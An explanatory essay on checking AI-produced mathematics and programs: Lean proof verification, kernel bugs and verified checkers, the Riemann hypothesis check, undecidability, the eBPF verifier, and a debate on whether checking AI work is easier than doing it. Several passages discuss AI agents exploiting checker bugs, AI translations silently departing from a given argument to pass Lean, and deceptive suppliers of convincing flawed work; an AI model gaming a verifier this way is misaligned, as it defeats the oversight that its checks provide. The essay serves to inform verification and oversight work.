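A finite proof can serve as a certificate for a claim about infinitely many cases. For example, the first n odd numbers always add up to n², as in 1 + 3 + 5 = 3². Testing a million values of n would leave infinitely many untested, but a short proof covers them all. For n = 0 there is nothing to add, and the sum is 0². If the first k odd numbers add up to k², then adding the next one, 2k + 1, gives k² + 2k + 1 = (k + 1)². Repeating this step from 0 eventually reaches any n.

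A proof assistant is a program that checks such proofs mechanically. In Lean, the proof assistant mathematicians working with AI use most, the definitions, the statement of the theorem and the proof are all code. Lean expands the proof into elementary steps, and a comparatively small component, the kernel, checks that each follows from the rules of logic, the axioms or earlier results. Other parts of Lean help people and AI models find the steps, but the kernel does not rely on them. As *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) explains, a proof that passes the kernel establishes its statement without anyone having to read the proof.

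Writing a proof in this form can expose gaps that readers miss. Hiroki Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, submitted a paper claiming that no 3 × 3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers. A reviewer thought it probably contained a mistake, declined to look for one, and suggested formalising the argument in Lean. Fukui (2026) recounts in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* that formalising the last step forced him to state separately a claim his manuscript had never proved. *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026) had already been through several independent AI reviews when its author asked GPT-5.6 Sol to formalise it. The work took eight days, and on the second day it revealed gaps in two of the arguments. The reviews had missed these gaps, and the model repaired them.

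The kernel establishes conformance by checking that the proof satisfies the formal statement, which is the specification. It cannot establish fidelity. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, warns that Lean can show that a statement has a proof but not that it is the statement someone intended. The guide also distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which may exploit the system, and it classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. This precaution is sensible because a model trained to get proofs accepted could learn to exploit any weakness in the check.

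### Four questions about a Lean proof

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. The following month Kevin Buzzard (2026), in *…and the proof is checked in Lean*, set out what people should ask before they call such a theorem correct. Buzzard is a mathematician at Imperial College London who has long promoted Lean. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises his four questions:

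1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Does the proof rely on a bug in Lean's kernel?

Buzzard illustrates the question about the statement with a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem. The real theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. His version amounts to

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3: aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

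This statement is false, although it looks right, because 0 is a natural number in Lean and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still compiles it because a false statement can be well formed.

A mistake like this would show up as soon as someone tried to prove the theorem and failed. Mistakes that make a theorem easier to prove are more dangerous. If no object meets a theorem's conditions, the theorem is true but empty, because it applies to nothing. *The Lebrun–Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026) acknowledges that its 240,000 lines of Lean include no formal example of a space that meets the theorem's geometric conditions. The missing example does not make the theorem empty, but the code alone does not rule that out. The paper also estimates, from GPT-6 Astra's review of a sample, that 40 to 50 pieces of the code would take significant work to verify.

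Formal proofs can also prove the wrong thing outside mathematics. *Automation and Validation*, a post on John D. Cook's blog, describes collision-avoidance software whose formal proof of correctness assumed that two objects were flying at exactly constant velocity and exactly the same altitude. The post concludes that proving the wrong thing is far more likely than an error in the theorem prover.

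How much a person has to read depends on the theorem. The statement of Fermat's theorem fits on one line, but a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture needed over 10,000 lines of new definitions when Buzzard wrote. The company Axiom announced that its system had proved the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. A slip in the definition of one of the groups would probably make the classification false and so unprovable. This reasoning works well for mistakes that make a theorem false, such as allowing zero in Fermat's theorem, but much less well for mistakes that make a theorem weaker or empty.

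*Paper2Lean* (2026) gives an idea of how often formal statements fail to match the originals. Its AI system formalised 20 research papers, and four experts compared the resulting statements with those in the papers. They judged 473 of 494 (95.7%) to be faithful. Lean accepted complete proofs of all 21 others. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (2026), Bastounis and colleagues dispute OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof on similar grounds.

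The Lean code published with a paper sometimes proves a different theorem from the paper's main one. According to Buzzard, 290 of OpenAI's theorems came with Lean code, and in around 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. *Formal Proof of an Anisotropic Calderón Uniqueness Theorem* (2026) cites another OpenAI result, on recovering geometric information from measurements at a boundary. The Lean code listed for that OpenAI result covers a different one, in which such measurements fail to determine an electrical conductivity. OpenAI described the code as accompanying the papers, so it made no false claim, but a reader who sees "includes Lean code" could easily assume that the code proves the main theorem.

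Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, therefore distinguish the proposition in Lean, the theorem in the paper and the achievement described in the publicity. They apply this distinction to ten results that OpenAI announced in August 2026, including a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture. The conjecture was that, for a certain class of infinite groups, an algebra built from a group determines which group it came from. OpenAI's Lean theorem provides an infinite family of different groups with the same algebra. Zhou (2026), in *ICC property (T) groups without W\*-superrigidity*, independently constructed two such groups. These two groups refute the conjecture even if OpenAI's argument turns out to be flawed, but they don't confirm the infinite family.

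Compiling the code can require a lot of hardware. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he tried to compile it in a sandbox and ran out of memory. He declined to endorse anything until he had seen the proof compile, and he got it to compile after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Even code that compiles may contain an incomplete proof. Lean lets authors leave a gap by writing "sorry", and *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) points out that a project can compile while its central theorem depends on such a gap several steps back.

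Even code without gaps can mislead readers about which statement it proves. In *A better Lean checker*, Jason Rute (2025) needed only two lines to make Lean accept a theorem displayed as "1 + 0 = 0". He had redefined the plus sign as multiplication, so the theorem stated that 1 × 0 = 0, which is true. The kernel worked correctly, and the official checks available at the time all passed.

The tool comparator guards against this. According to its entry in Reservoir, Lean's package index, the user supplies a "challenge" file with the intended theorem and a blank where the proof should be, a "solution" file with the finished proof, and a list of permitted axioms. Comparator checks that both files state the same theorem and that the proof uses only the permitted axioms. In Rute's example, the challenge would use ordinary addition, so the statements would not match. A person still has to read the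 challenge, but it is usually far shorter than the proof.

### Bugs in the checker

The remaining question is whether the kernel itself works. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. Mathematicians believe the conjecture is true. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, and so did nanoda, a separate checker that Chris Bailey wrote in the programming language Rust.

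The disproof was invalid, as Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). For a certain kind of nested definition, Lean's kernel built an auxiliary version in which some parameters no longer appeared, so it never checked them. An invalid expression in one of those parameters could be used to prove a contradiction, and anything follows from a contradiction. Nanoda did check those parameters, but the week-old version that accepted the disproof had an unrelated bug that let the same expression through. Lean's developers fixed the kernel bug an hour after it was reported.

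Lawrence Paulson, who developed the proof assistant Isabelle, blames the design of Lean's kernel in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026). He argues that it contains complicated features that other systems build from a few simple axioms, outside the part that everyone has to trust. He also doubts the value of rechecking, since he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a false proof that a kernel had accepted. Two days later, de Moura reported that an OpenAI system specialised in cybersecurity had found more errors in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. This shows that a second checker can help, though it does not quite contradict Paulson, because the errors came from a deliberate search rather than from published false proofs.

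Bugs outside the kernel can also mislead users. Marc Ilunga (2026), in *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin*, used a bug in one of Lean's text-handling functions to make the editor display check marks beside a tiny, nonsensical proof of the theorem. The bug affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1.

In response to the kernel bugs, Lean's developers built checkers with their own correctness proofs. In *Riemann con leche*, Joachim Breitner (2026) recalls that AI models had become very good at finding bugs, and that people worried an AI agent might exploit one instead of proving the theorem. He had not seen an agent do this unless someone asked it to. In late July he began the work that led to a checker called con-leche.

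Claude models wrote the proof checker con-leche and its correctness proof under Breitner's close supervision. According to de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, the correctness proof shows that anything con-leche accepts has an interpretation in set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. If set theory is free of contradictions, con-leche's method will never accept a proof of one. The program checks Mathlib, Lean's 2.5-million-line library of mathematics, in about 100 seconds on eight threads.

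A correct program can still give wrong results if the software that compiles or runs it is faulty. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, and then proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking method. The two programs rely on different compilers, so the same bug is unlikely to affect both. Some circularity remains, because Lean's official kernel checked the correctness proof of con-leche. A kernel bug could have let a flawed proof through, but only if this particular proof happened to trigger it.

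### Checking the Riemann hypothesis

These checkers were soon tested on a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge had found with Claude and released on 20 November 2026. He published a four-page note without the argument and, by Fukui's count, 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files. Nobody could have read all of that in a day, but the maintainers of Lean and Mathlib had certified the result by the following afternoon. They worked through Buzzard's four questions in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

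The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, written ζ, whose zeros are closely related to the distribution of the prime numbers. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that every other zero has real part 1/2. Mathlib already contained a one-line statement of it, which in ordinary notation is

for every complex number s: if ζ(s) = 0, s ≠ 1, and s ≠ −2(n + 1) for every natural number n, then Re(s) = 1/2.

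The statement was written with the kind of care missing from the faulty Fermat theorem. Because Lean's natural numbers start at 0, it uses "n + 1" to make the list of exceptions start at −2. The zeta function has no value at s = 1, but functions in Lean need a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one and the statement excludes that point.

The line also depends on Mathlib's definition of ζ. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described the formal statement well before the proof appeared, as well as a Lean proof of a classical theorem about primes that uses the same family of functions. People had therefore examined the definitions and used them in known mathematics before anyone had a reason to adapt them to Alpöge's proof. To confirm that nobody had altered them since, Andrew Sutherland compared all 8,322 compiled Mathlib files with the official copies and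 found them byte-for-byte identical (*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, had compiled all 175,187 files without errors by 16:43 UTC on the day of the release. The Lean and Mathlib communities report that dozens of people also compiled the code and got the same exported proof, a file that lists every elementary step. Sutherland's copy was 62 gigabytes.

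To check that the code proved the right theorem, volunteers wrote a short challenge file that imported only Mathlib. Comparator and a separate comparison tool in con-leche both confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched Mathlib's statement exactly. The proof used only Lean's three standard axioms.

Several programs then checked the exported proof. In Sutherland's tests, nanoda accepted it in 27 minutes and 42 seconds on 80 threads, and con-leche accepted it in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 threads. Lean's official kernel, which can use only one thread on the exported file, was still running that evening. By the next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities had reported that the official kernel, con-ron and several other checkers had accepted the proof too. Michael Rubinstein repeated the main checks at the University of Waterloo and found no errors (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann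 Hypothesis*, 2026).

Some runs did not succeed at first. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean did not support one type of definition in the proof, so they stopped without a verdict, and Sutherland had to use a newer version of con-leche. Another checker, lean4lean, reached its step limit on five files but accepted them when Sutherland raised the limit. None of these checkers had found a fault in the proof, so a user who treated every unsuccessful run as a failed proof would have rejected a correct one.

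Using several checkers was especially worthwhile here. Sutherland compiled the code with Lean 4.33.1, one of the versions with the fault that Ilunga exploited, so a clean compilation was not enough by itself. Claude models had written both the proof and con-leche, and Sutherland and Rubinstein each used Anthropic's coding agent to run their checks. Nanoda and Lean's official kernel provide evidence from software that Claude did not write. Sutherland published his files and instructions, so anyone with about 50 gigabytes of memory can run the fastest check.

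All this establishes that the Riemann hypothesis is true, though not why, and mathematicians are still working to understand the argument. Fukui recounts that on 25 November a rewritten version proved the same theorems in 112,827 lines, about 150 times fewer than before. Six kernels had accepted it by the next day. Because the theorems had not changed, nobody needed to examine their statements again.

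## Why no procedure can check every program, and what can be checked anyway

Lean and the other proof checkers need a finished proof, but a user who asks an AI system for a program usually gets only the program. The user would like a tool that checks whether the program does its job. A theorem that Alan Turing published in 1936 implies that no such tool can work for every program, though a great deal can still be checked.

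### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Turing's result about the halting problem is that no program H can correctly answer, for every program M and input w and in finitely many steps, whether M ever stops when it runs on w.

Suppose H exists, and use it to write a program D. D takes the text of any program P as input and uses H to find out whether P stops when given its own text. If H answers "yes", D loops forever, and if H answers "no", D stops. Now run D on its own text. D does the opposite of H's answer, so H is wrong either way and cannot exist.

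Turing's theorem concerns an idealised computer with unlimited memory. A real computer has finitely many states, so in principle one could detect an endless loop by waiting for a state to repeat. But a gigabyte of memory has about 2 to the power of 8.6 billion possible states, so this doesn't help in practice.

Henry Gordon Rice published a broader result in 1953. Let S be any set of functions from inputs to outputs, where a function may have no value on some inputs because the program never stops on them. If at least one program computes a function in S and at least one computes a function outside it, then no procedure can determine, for every program, whether the function it computes is in S. The result covers properties such as "sorts every list correctly" and "never outputs a negative number". It does not cover questions about a program's text or how it runs. For example, we can check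 whether a program is under 100 lines long by counting them, and whether it stops within 1,000 steps on a given input by running it for 1,000 steps.

Sorting shows how the impossibility carries over from halting to correctness. Take any M and w, and write this function:

```
def sort_A(numbers):
    run M on w until it stops
    return sorted(numbers)
```

Anyone can write `sort_A` without knowing whether M stops on w. If M stops, `sort_A` sorts every list correctly after a delay. If M never stops, `sort_A` never starts sorting and returns nothing. A perfect checker for "sorts correctly" could therefore be used on `sort_A` to determine whether M stops on w. That would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so no such checker exists.

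It would not help to insist on programs that always finish. Consider a second function:

```
def sort_B(numbers):
    run M on w for len(numbers) steps
    if M has stopped: return []
    return sorted(numbers)
```

`sort_B` finishes on every list. If M stops after t steps, `sort_B` correctly sorts every list with fewer than t items and returns an empty list for the rest. If M never stops, `sort_B` sorts every list correctly. It is therefore correct exactly when M never stops, so a perfect checker for programs that always finish would also solve the halting problem.

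A tester can expose a fault in `sort_B` with one sufficiently long list. But if `sort_A` is faulty, it never finishes, and a tester who gives up after a week cannot rule out that it was about to succeed.

### What the theorem leaves open for a single program

For any particular M and w, either a very short program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" gives the right answer. Turing's proof rules out a single method that works for all programs, but a person or an AI system may still be able to work out which of these two is right.

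People do settle questions about real sorting programs. In 2015 Stijn de Gouw and colleagues tried to prove that a sorting method in Java's standard library never crashes. They found a bug that crashed it on certain very long lists, the shortest with 67,108,864 items. Much like `sort_B`, the method had passed every test on lists of ordinary length. They repaired it and proved that the new version does not crash in this way.

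Take any set of proof rules that never proves anything false and whose proofs a computer can check. Some programs run forever without the rules being able to prove it, and which programs these are depends on the rules. Suppose instead that the rules could prove "M never stops on w" for every program M and input w where that is true. Then one could run M on w while searching through all possible proofs, and eventually either M would stop or a proof would turn up. This would solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

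### How small a hard program can be

Busy Beaver machines, which the mathematician Tibor Radó introduced in 1962, show how little code this takes. Each is a simple computer that reads and writes 0s and 1s on an endless tape. A machine with n states has 2n rules, one for each combination of state and symbol. Among the n-state machines that eventually stop when started on a blank tape, BB(n) is the number of steps taken by the one that runs longest. Anyone who knew BB(n) could settle the halting problem for every n-state machine on a blank tape by running it for BB(n) steps. If it hadn't stopped by then, it never would. Therefore, no program can compute BB(n) for every n.

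The first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107. In 1989, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that stops after 47,176,870 steps. In 2024, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge proved that no five-state machine runs longer and then stops, and checked the proof in the proof assistant Coq. If M is Marxen and Buntrock's machine, which has only ten rules, `sort_B` works on every list of up to 47,176,869 items and fails on every longer one.

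Some six-state machines lead to open problems in mathematics. One of them, nicknamed Antihydra, in effect starts with the number 8 and repeatedly multiplies by one and a half, rounding down: 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135, 202, 303 and so on. It stops if the sequence ever contains more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. Only three of the first ten numbers are odd, and the pattern looks like coin tossing, so hardly anyone expects the machine to stop. As of mid-2025, nobody had proved that it doesn't, and BB(6) was unknown. Another six-state machine, found that year by a contributor to the collaboration, does stop, but only after more steps than a tower of powers 10^10^10… with ten million tens.

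If set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is consistent, it cannot settle whether some larger machines ever stop. Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson built one with 7,910 states in 2016. Stefan O'Rear and later Johannes Riebel needed fewer than 750 states for machines that search for a contradiction in set theory and stop if they find one. Kurt Gödel proved that set theory, if consistent, cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove that these machines run forever. If M is Riebel's machine, `sort_B` is almost certainly a correct sorting function, but the standard axioms cannot prove it.

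Nobody would write such a function to sort a list. Hard cases can be small, but a programmer who wants a dependable sort can avoid them.

### Four ways round, and what each costs

One way to avoid hard programs is to restrict the language so that every loop must have a fixed limit when it starts. Every program then finishes, but some useful programs become impossible to write. Suppose the programs in such a language are numbered, and take the task "run program n on the input n, then add 1". This task always finishes, but no program in the language can perform it, because that program, run on its own number, would have to return one more than it returns. A program that can run every program in the language therefore cannot be written in the language itself. Correctness is still undecidable, because `sort_B` needs only loops with fixed limits. Making correctness decidable requires a much weaker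 language. Regular expressions, the patterns programmers use to search text, are weak enough in their basic form that a procedure can always determine whether two of them match exactly the same text.

A user can also demand a proof along with the program. George Necula and Peter Lee proposed this in 1996 for operating systems that run untrusted code. No procedure can decide for every program whether it sorts correctly, but checking a proof that a particular program does so is a routine calculation. Whoever wrote the program has to produce the proof, and AI systems can now do much of that work. The user has to reject any program that arrives without a proof, even a correct one, and some correct programs have no proof under the chosen rules.

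A checker can avoid false answers by sometimes answering "don't know". This guarantee is of little use by itself, since a checker that always answers "don't know" is never wrong. It also matters how often the checker reaches a verdict on the programs people write. Turing's argument also shows that any checker that never gives a false answer can be improved. D is built as before, but now stops when the checker answers "no" *or* "don't know". Since the checker never gives a false answer, it must answer "don't know" about D running on its own text, and D then stops. This reasoning settles a case that the checker couldn't. The case can be added to the checker, but the same construction then produces another.

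The last way is to limit the length of the input and the running time, so that a computer can try every case. *A Note on the Hardness of Verifying and Generating Reductions* (2026) analyzes how hard this check is for reductions, which are programs that translate each instance of one yes-or-no problem into an instance of another with the same answer. Without limits, no procedure can always tell whether a fast reduction between two given problems exists. The proof uses reductions to a problem whose answer is always "no". Such a reduction exists only if the answer to the original problem is always "no" too, and by Rice's theorem no procedure can determine that for every program.

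With limits, checking a proposed reduction becomes decidable but may still be very hard. If a quick calculation answers each instance of both problems, the check is coNP-complete, or among the hardest problems in co-NP. An incorrect reduction then has a short certificate: one input where the two answers differ. It may have no short certificate if the problems are like the dean's housing problem, where only a "yes" is known to have one. Even if someone points to an input on which the reduction goes wrong, confirming the error may require showing that no acceptable choice of a hundred students exists. A check with limits always finishes in principle, but each extra bit of input doubles the number of cases.

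### Rejecting whatever the checker cannot show to be safe

Linux combines several of these methods. Its eBPF system lets users load small programs into the kernel, the core of the operating system, for example to filter network traffic. A bad memory access or an endless loop there could crash or freeze the whole machine, so a component called the verifier checks every program before it runs.

The verifier follows the possible paths through the program one instruction at a time and records the values each register (a slot that holds one value) could contain. A byte from a network packet could be anything from 0 to 255, so the verifier rejects a program that uses that byte as a position in a table of 64 one-byte entries. If the programmer adds an instruction that keeps only the byte's last six bits, the range shrinks to 0–63 and the verifier accepts the program. Similarly, a program that reads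 the fourteenth byte of a packet must first check that the packet is at least 14 bytes long, even if every packet on that network is longer.

The verifier shortens the check by skipping a path when it has already approved the same point in the program with the same or a wider range of values. It rejects a program if the check exceeds a million instructions. Before 2019 it rejected programs with loops, but it now accepts a loop that it can follow to the end within that limit.

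This design produces false rejections. Suppose a program's logic guarantees that a − b is always between 0 and 63, and so is always a safe position in the table. If the verifier has recorded only that each number lies between 0 and 255, it calculates that a − b could be anything from −255 to 255 and rejects the program. To get the program accepted, the programmer then adds a comparison that can never fail.

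The verifier sometimes accepts unsafe programs, which it is not supposed to do. At a hacking contest in 2020, Manfred Paul exploited an error in how it calculated ranges for some 32-bit operations. A program could pass the check, access forbidden memory, and give an ordinary user control of the machine. Even with a perfect verifier, a pass would mean only that the program is safe to run, so a filter that blocks the wrong packets could still pass.

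### Is checking easier than doing?

The verifier's policy of rejecting anything it cannot check was also central to a 2022 exchange between John Wentworth and Paul Christiano, who research AI alignment, or how to make AI systems do what people intend. They disagreed about whether checking work is generally easier than doing it, which affects how much work people can safely hand over to AI.

People often infer from P versus NP that checking a solution is generally easier than finding one, and Wentworth objected to this inference. Solutions to problems in NP are easy to check by definition, so if P and NP differ, it follows only that some of these easily checked solutions are hard to find. His counterexample was the halting problem. Writing a program that halts is trivial, but no procedure can verify whether an arbitrary program halts.

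Christiano replied that the intuition comes from ordinary experience. Reviewing a paper takes less work than writing one, and people can tell that software is useful to them without being able to write it. He compared Wentworth's example to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Checking a pile of 6.0000001 inches would require very precise instruments and a definition of "tall", but the customer can ask for a taller pile. Similarly, someone who asks for a program that halts and receives one that searches for a contradiction in arithmetic can reject it.

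This answers the halting example, because Wentworth compared writing one program of one's own choice with judging any program at all. Another participant made the related point that checking the answer to a fixed yes-or-no question need never be harder than answering it, because the checker can ignore the evidence and work out the answer directly. But sending work back succeeds only if some version of the work is both good enough and easy to check. Sorting functions meet that condition, but a request for the best fridge for one's long-term needs, an example from a related discussion, may not, because the customer cannot write down a test that any fridge would have to pass.

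Wentworth replied that a supplier who wants to deceive the customer will look for work that the customer wrongly finds convincing, so the customer never thinks to send it back. He added that reviewing papers is easy only because reviewers don't have to catch every error, and that hardly anybody would feel competent to review if missing one meant a death sentence. Christiano answered that on those terms nobody would be competent to write papers either, and that delegation needs only a meaningful chance of catching a fraud.

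How likely a check must be to catch a problem depends on what happens when it fails. Catching a fair share of the fraud may be enough if a mistake does little harm and the supplier loses business when caught, but not if a single undetected flaw could do irreversible harm. The eBPF verifier shows that a mechanical rule against unclear programs helps against adversaries, since a hostile programmer can't use persuasion to get around it. Paul's attack shows that adversaries then target the rule's own errors.

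Christiano's most useful point was that a hard search can produce a claim that is easy to check. An expert may take weeks to find a security flaw in a large program, but confirming a correctly identified flaw is usually quick. People could therefore have AI systems look for flaws in other AI systems' work. He challenged Wentworth to find a vulnerability that would be really hard to confirm even after someone had pointed it out.

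Wentworth thought the lack of such examples was weak evidence, because people would mostly fail to notice them even if they were common. He suggested looking at contests for deliberately obscure code, and at juries, who often seem unable to tell which lawyer's argument is right. Christiano replied that people could look for graded cases, such as flaws that take an hour, ten hours or a hundred hours to confirm. They could also use fields where the truth eventually comes out. For example, if nobody can follow an argument that a program is vulnerable, the person making the argument can show it by attacking the program. Christiano had looked at entries in the Underhanded C Contest, whose entrants hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone explained them.

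Wentworth is right that an absence of noticed failures proves little, but Christiano's tests are a good response because they don't depend on noticing failures by chance. The claim that a correctly identified flaw is easy to confirm is true of flaws that can be demonstrated, for example by an input that makes `sort_B` return an empty list or an attack that gets into a computer, but not of every flaw. When M runs forever, "this function never returns" is a true and serious criticism of `sort_A`, and in some cases nobody could confirm it. The user can still reject a function because nobody has shown that it finishes, though this is a lack of evidence and not a confirmed flaw.

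Another participant objected that confirming individual flaws does not show that none remain, so a loop in which an AI system reports a flaw and a programmer fixes it cannot by itself show that a program is free of flaws. The participant added that fixes can conflict. In a medical test, for example, giving everyone the same result easily eliminates either false positives or false negatives, but eliminating both is hard. The objection about remaining flaws is correct, because "there are no flaws" is a universal claim and each confirmed flaw establishes only an existence claim. A search that stops finding flaws supports the universal claim only as far as there is reason to believe it would have found any flaw that existed, so a good deal depends on how well AI critics perform in practice.

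### Translating mathematical prose

A critic looking for flaws has to know what counts as a flaw, which is harder when the specification is written in prose. Bastounis and colleagues argued in October 2026 that faithfully translating mathematical prose into a formal language like Lean is, in general, harder than the halting problem.

They distinguish two tasks for an AI system. The first is to prove a theorem that somebody has already stated correctly in Lean, and any proof that Lean accepts is enough. The second is to translate an entire text so that each definition, statement and argument keeps its meaning. *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* similarly separates translating a statement, where the result has to mean what the mathematician meant, from translating a proof.

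Their theorem is about translating entire texts, and it rests on an imaginary textbook. The author of the textbook gives a computer program that lists polynomials with whole-number coefficients, chooses one of them, p, and defines n as the smallest natural number for which

p(n, x₁, …, x_k) = 0

has no solution in natural numbers x₁, …, x_k. The author then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but the remark assumes that n exists. If every value of n gives an equation with a solution, then "the smallest n without one" refers to nothing, and neither does r.

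Bastounis and colleagues prove that when k is at least 9 and the list includes every such polynomial, no procedure can determine for every choice of p whether n exists, even with access to a perfect solver for the halting problem. The proof relies on the solution to Hilbert's tenth problem, which showed that for any program one can construct a polynomial equation that has a solution exactly when the program stops. With a suitable p, some n gives an equation with no solution exactly when a given program runs forever on some input. A procedure with a perfect halting solver could test the inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on until it found such an input, but if there were none, it would go on testing forever. By adding further layers of "for every" and "there exists" to the definition, the researchers get still harder problems, with no upper limit on the difficulty.

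Lean's acceptance does not resolve the difficulty. If p = x₁ + x₂ − n, the equation always has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0, so the textbook's n does not exist. But Lean's standard operation for "the smallest element of a set of natural numbers" returns 0 when the set is empty. A translation that uses this operation silently sets n = 0 and r = 1, and Lean accepts a theorem about a number that is not defined in the textbook.

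The result depends on strong assumptions. For every text in an infinite family, the translator must return either a faithful translation or the verdict that none is possible. It may not answer "don't know" or get help from the author. The same demands made it impossible to check every program, and relaxing them helps here too. The translator could flag the missing proof that n exists, or write the theorem with the explicit condition "if there is a smallest such n". Bastounis and colleagues could fairly reply that this changes the text, whose author took n's existence for granted. Still, the changed version makes clear what remains unproved, and a translator can write it without solving any hard problem.

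The theorem also covers a narrower kind of ambiguity than the word suggests. In the textbook, everyone agrees on what the words mean, and the difficulty is telling whether the thing they describe exists. The theorem does not apply to requests like "remove duplicates", where it is unclear what someone wants.

### The dispute over the Navier–Stokes translation

Their practical example is OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI announced on 8 September 2026 that 10,000 AI agents had shown that solutions can "blow up", and Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result. According to OpenAI's account, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the agents found the proof after about 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours writing and verifying the Lean version.

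Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, and they take no position on whether the argument in OpenAI's paper is correct. Their complaint is that the code proves the theorem by a partly different route, so its acceptance does not vouch for the paper. One discrepancy is in a lemma that bounds the solution of an equation in terms of the function F on its right-hand side. Write ‖F‖ₘ for the largest size that F or any of its derivatives up to order m reaches, and N⁻¹F for the solution. Then the two versions are

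OpenAI's paper: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C · ‖F‖ₘ₊₄

Lean code: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K · ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

where C and K do not depend on F. Both arguments split F into waves and add up a bound for each wave. Solving the equation can magnify a wave roughly in proportion to its frequency k, and each extra derivative of F makes the bound shrink faster as k grows. With four extra derivatives, the bounds fall like 1/k³, fast enough for their sum over a two-dimensional grid of frequencies to be finite. The Lean code uses bounds that fall like 1/k⁴, which takes a fifth derivative. The Lean lemma is therefore weaker than the one in the paper. This did no harm to the final theorem, since Lean accepted the whole proof, but a mathematician who cited the paper's version as computer-checked would be mistaken.

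The other discrepancy affects a step in proving that two solutions of the equations must be the same. The bound in OpenAI's paper depends on how much the two solutions' velocities differ in a region. The bound in the Lean version also depends on how steeply that difference varies, because the code replaces a theorem cited from the literature with a more elementary one. The two bounds are hard to compare, and the arguments behind them differ substantially.

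When the only test is whether Lean accepts the proof of a given statement, the AI system revises its attempt until it passes, and nothing compares the result with the original argument. If that argument is wrong, the system can succeed only by departing from it. Bastounis and colleagues demonstrated this with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof that factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the polynomial equals 1. They asked the model to put this argument into Lean, and it returned a valid proof with the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Some developers present such repairs as a feature. Scientific American reported that Math, Inc.'s systems can detect and correct minor errors in the papers they translate.

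Whether the discrepancies matter depends on the user's intent. A user checking whether the theorem is true needs a faithful statement and an accepted proof, and a mistranslated lemma cannot make that proof invalid. A user who wants to learn the method from OpenAI's paper, or to build on one of its lemmas, needs evidence about the paper itself. OpenAI described its code as formalising "the results presented in" the paper, which is accurate for the main theorem but misleading for the lemma.

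The dispute is also relevant to Christiano's claim about confirming flaws. GPT-6 Astra took just over three minutes to report each discrepancy when asked, but Bastounis and colleagues say that checking the examples by hand is delicate and very time-consuming. They also warn that there may be more. Nobody appears to have published a reply to their paper.

Howlett (2026), in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, reports that OpenAI's proof seems eligible for the million-dollar prize only through a controversial loophole. If so, the official wording of the problem may not capture what mathematicians wanted to know, and even a perfect translation of OpenAI's paper would not fix that mismatch.

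Bastounis and colleagues have stronger practical evidence about translating whole texts. In spring 2026, Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. Meta had used other AI systems to check that the translations were faithful. Jack McCarthy, a Lean user, looked at one book in which Meta counted 56% of the target statements as translated, and he could not find a single one without a fatal error. Another user reported that the successes in the algebraic geometry folder were exactly the results that Lean's library already contained.

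### When the author can be asked

None of those textbooks' authors took part in the translation. In *FormalScience* (Meadows, Zhang and Freitas, 2026), a person stays involved while AI agents translate scientific arguments into Lean, including arguments from physics, where specialised notation makes translation harder. That person can settle which of two readings is right, as a user can by answering TiCoder's questions about code.

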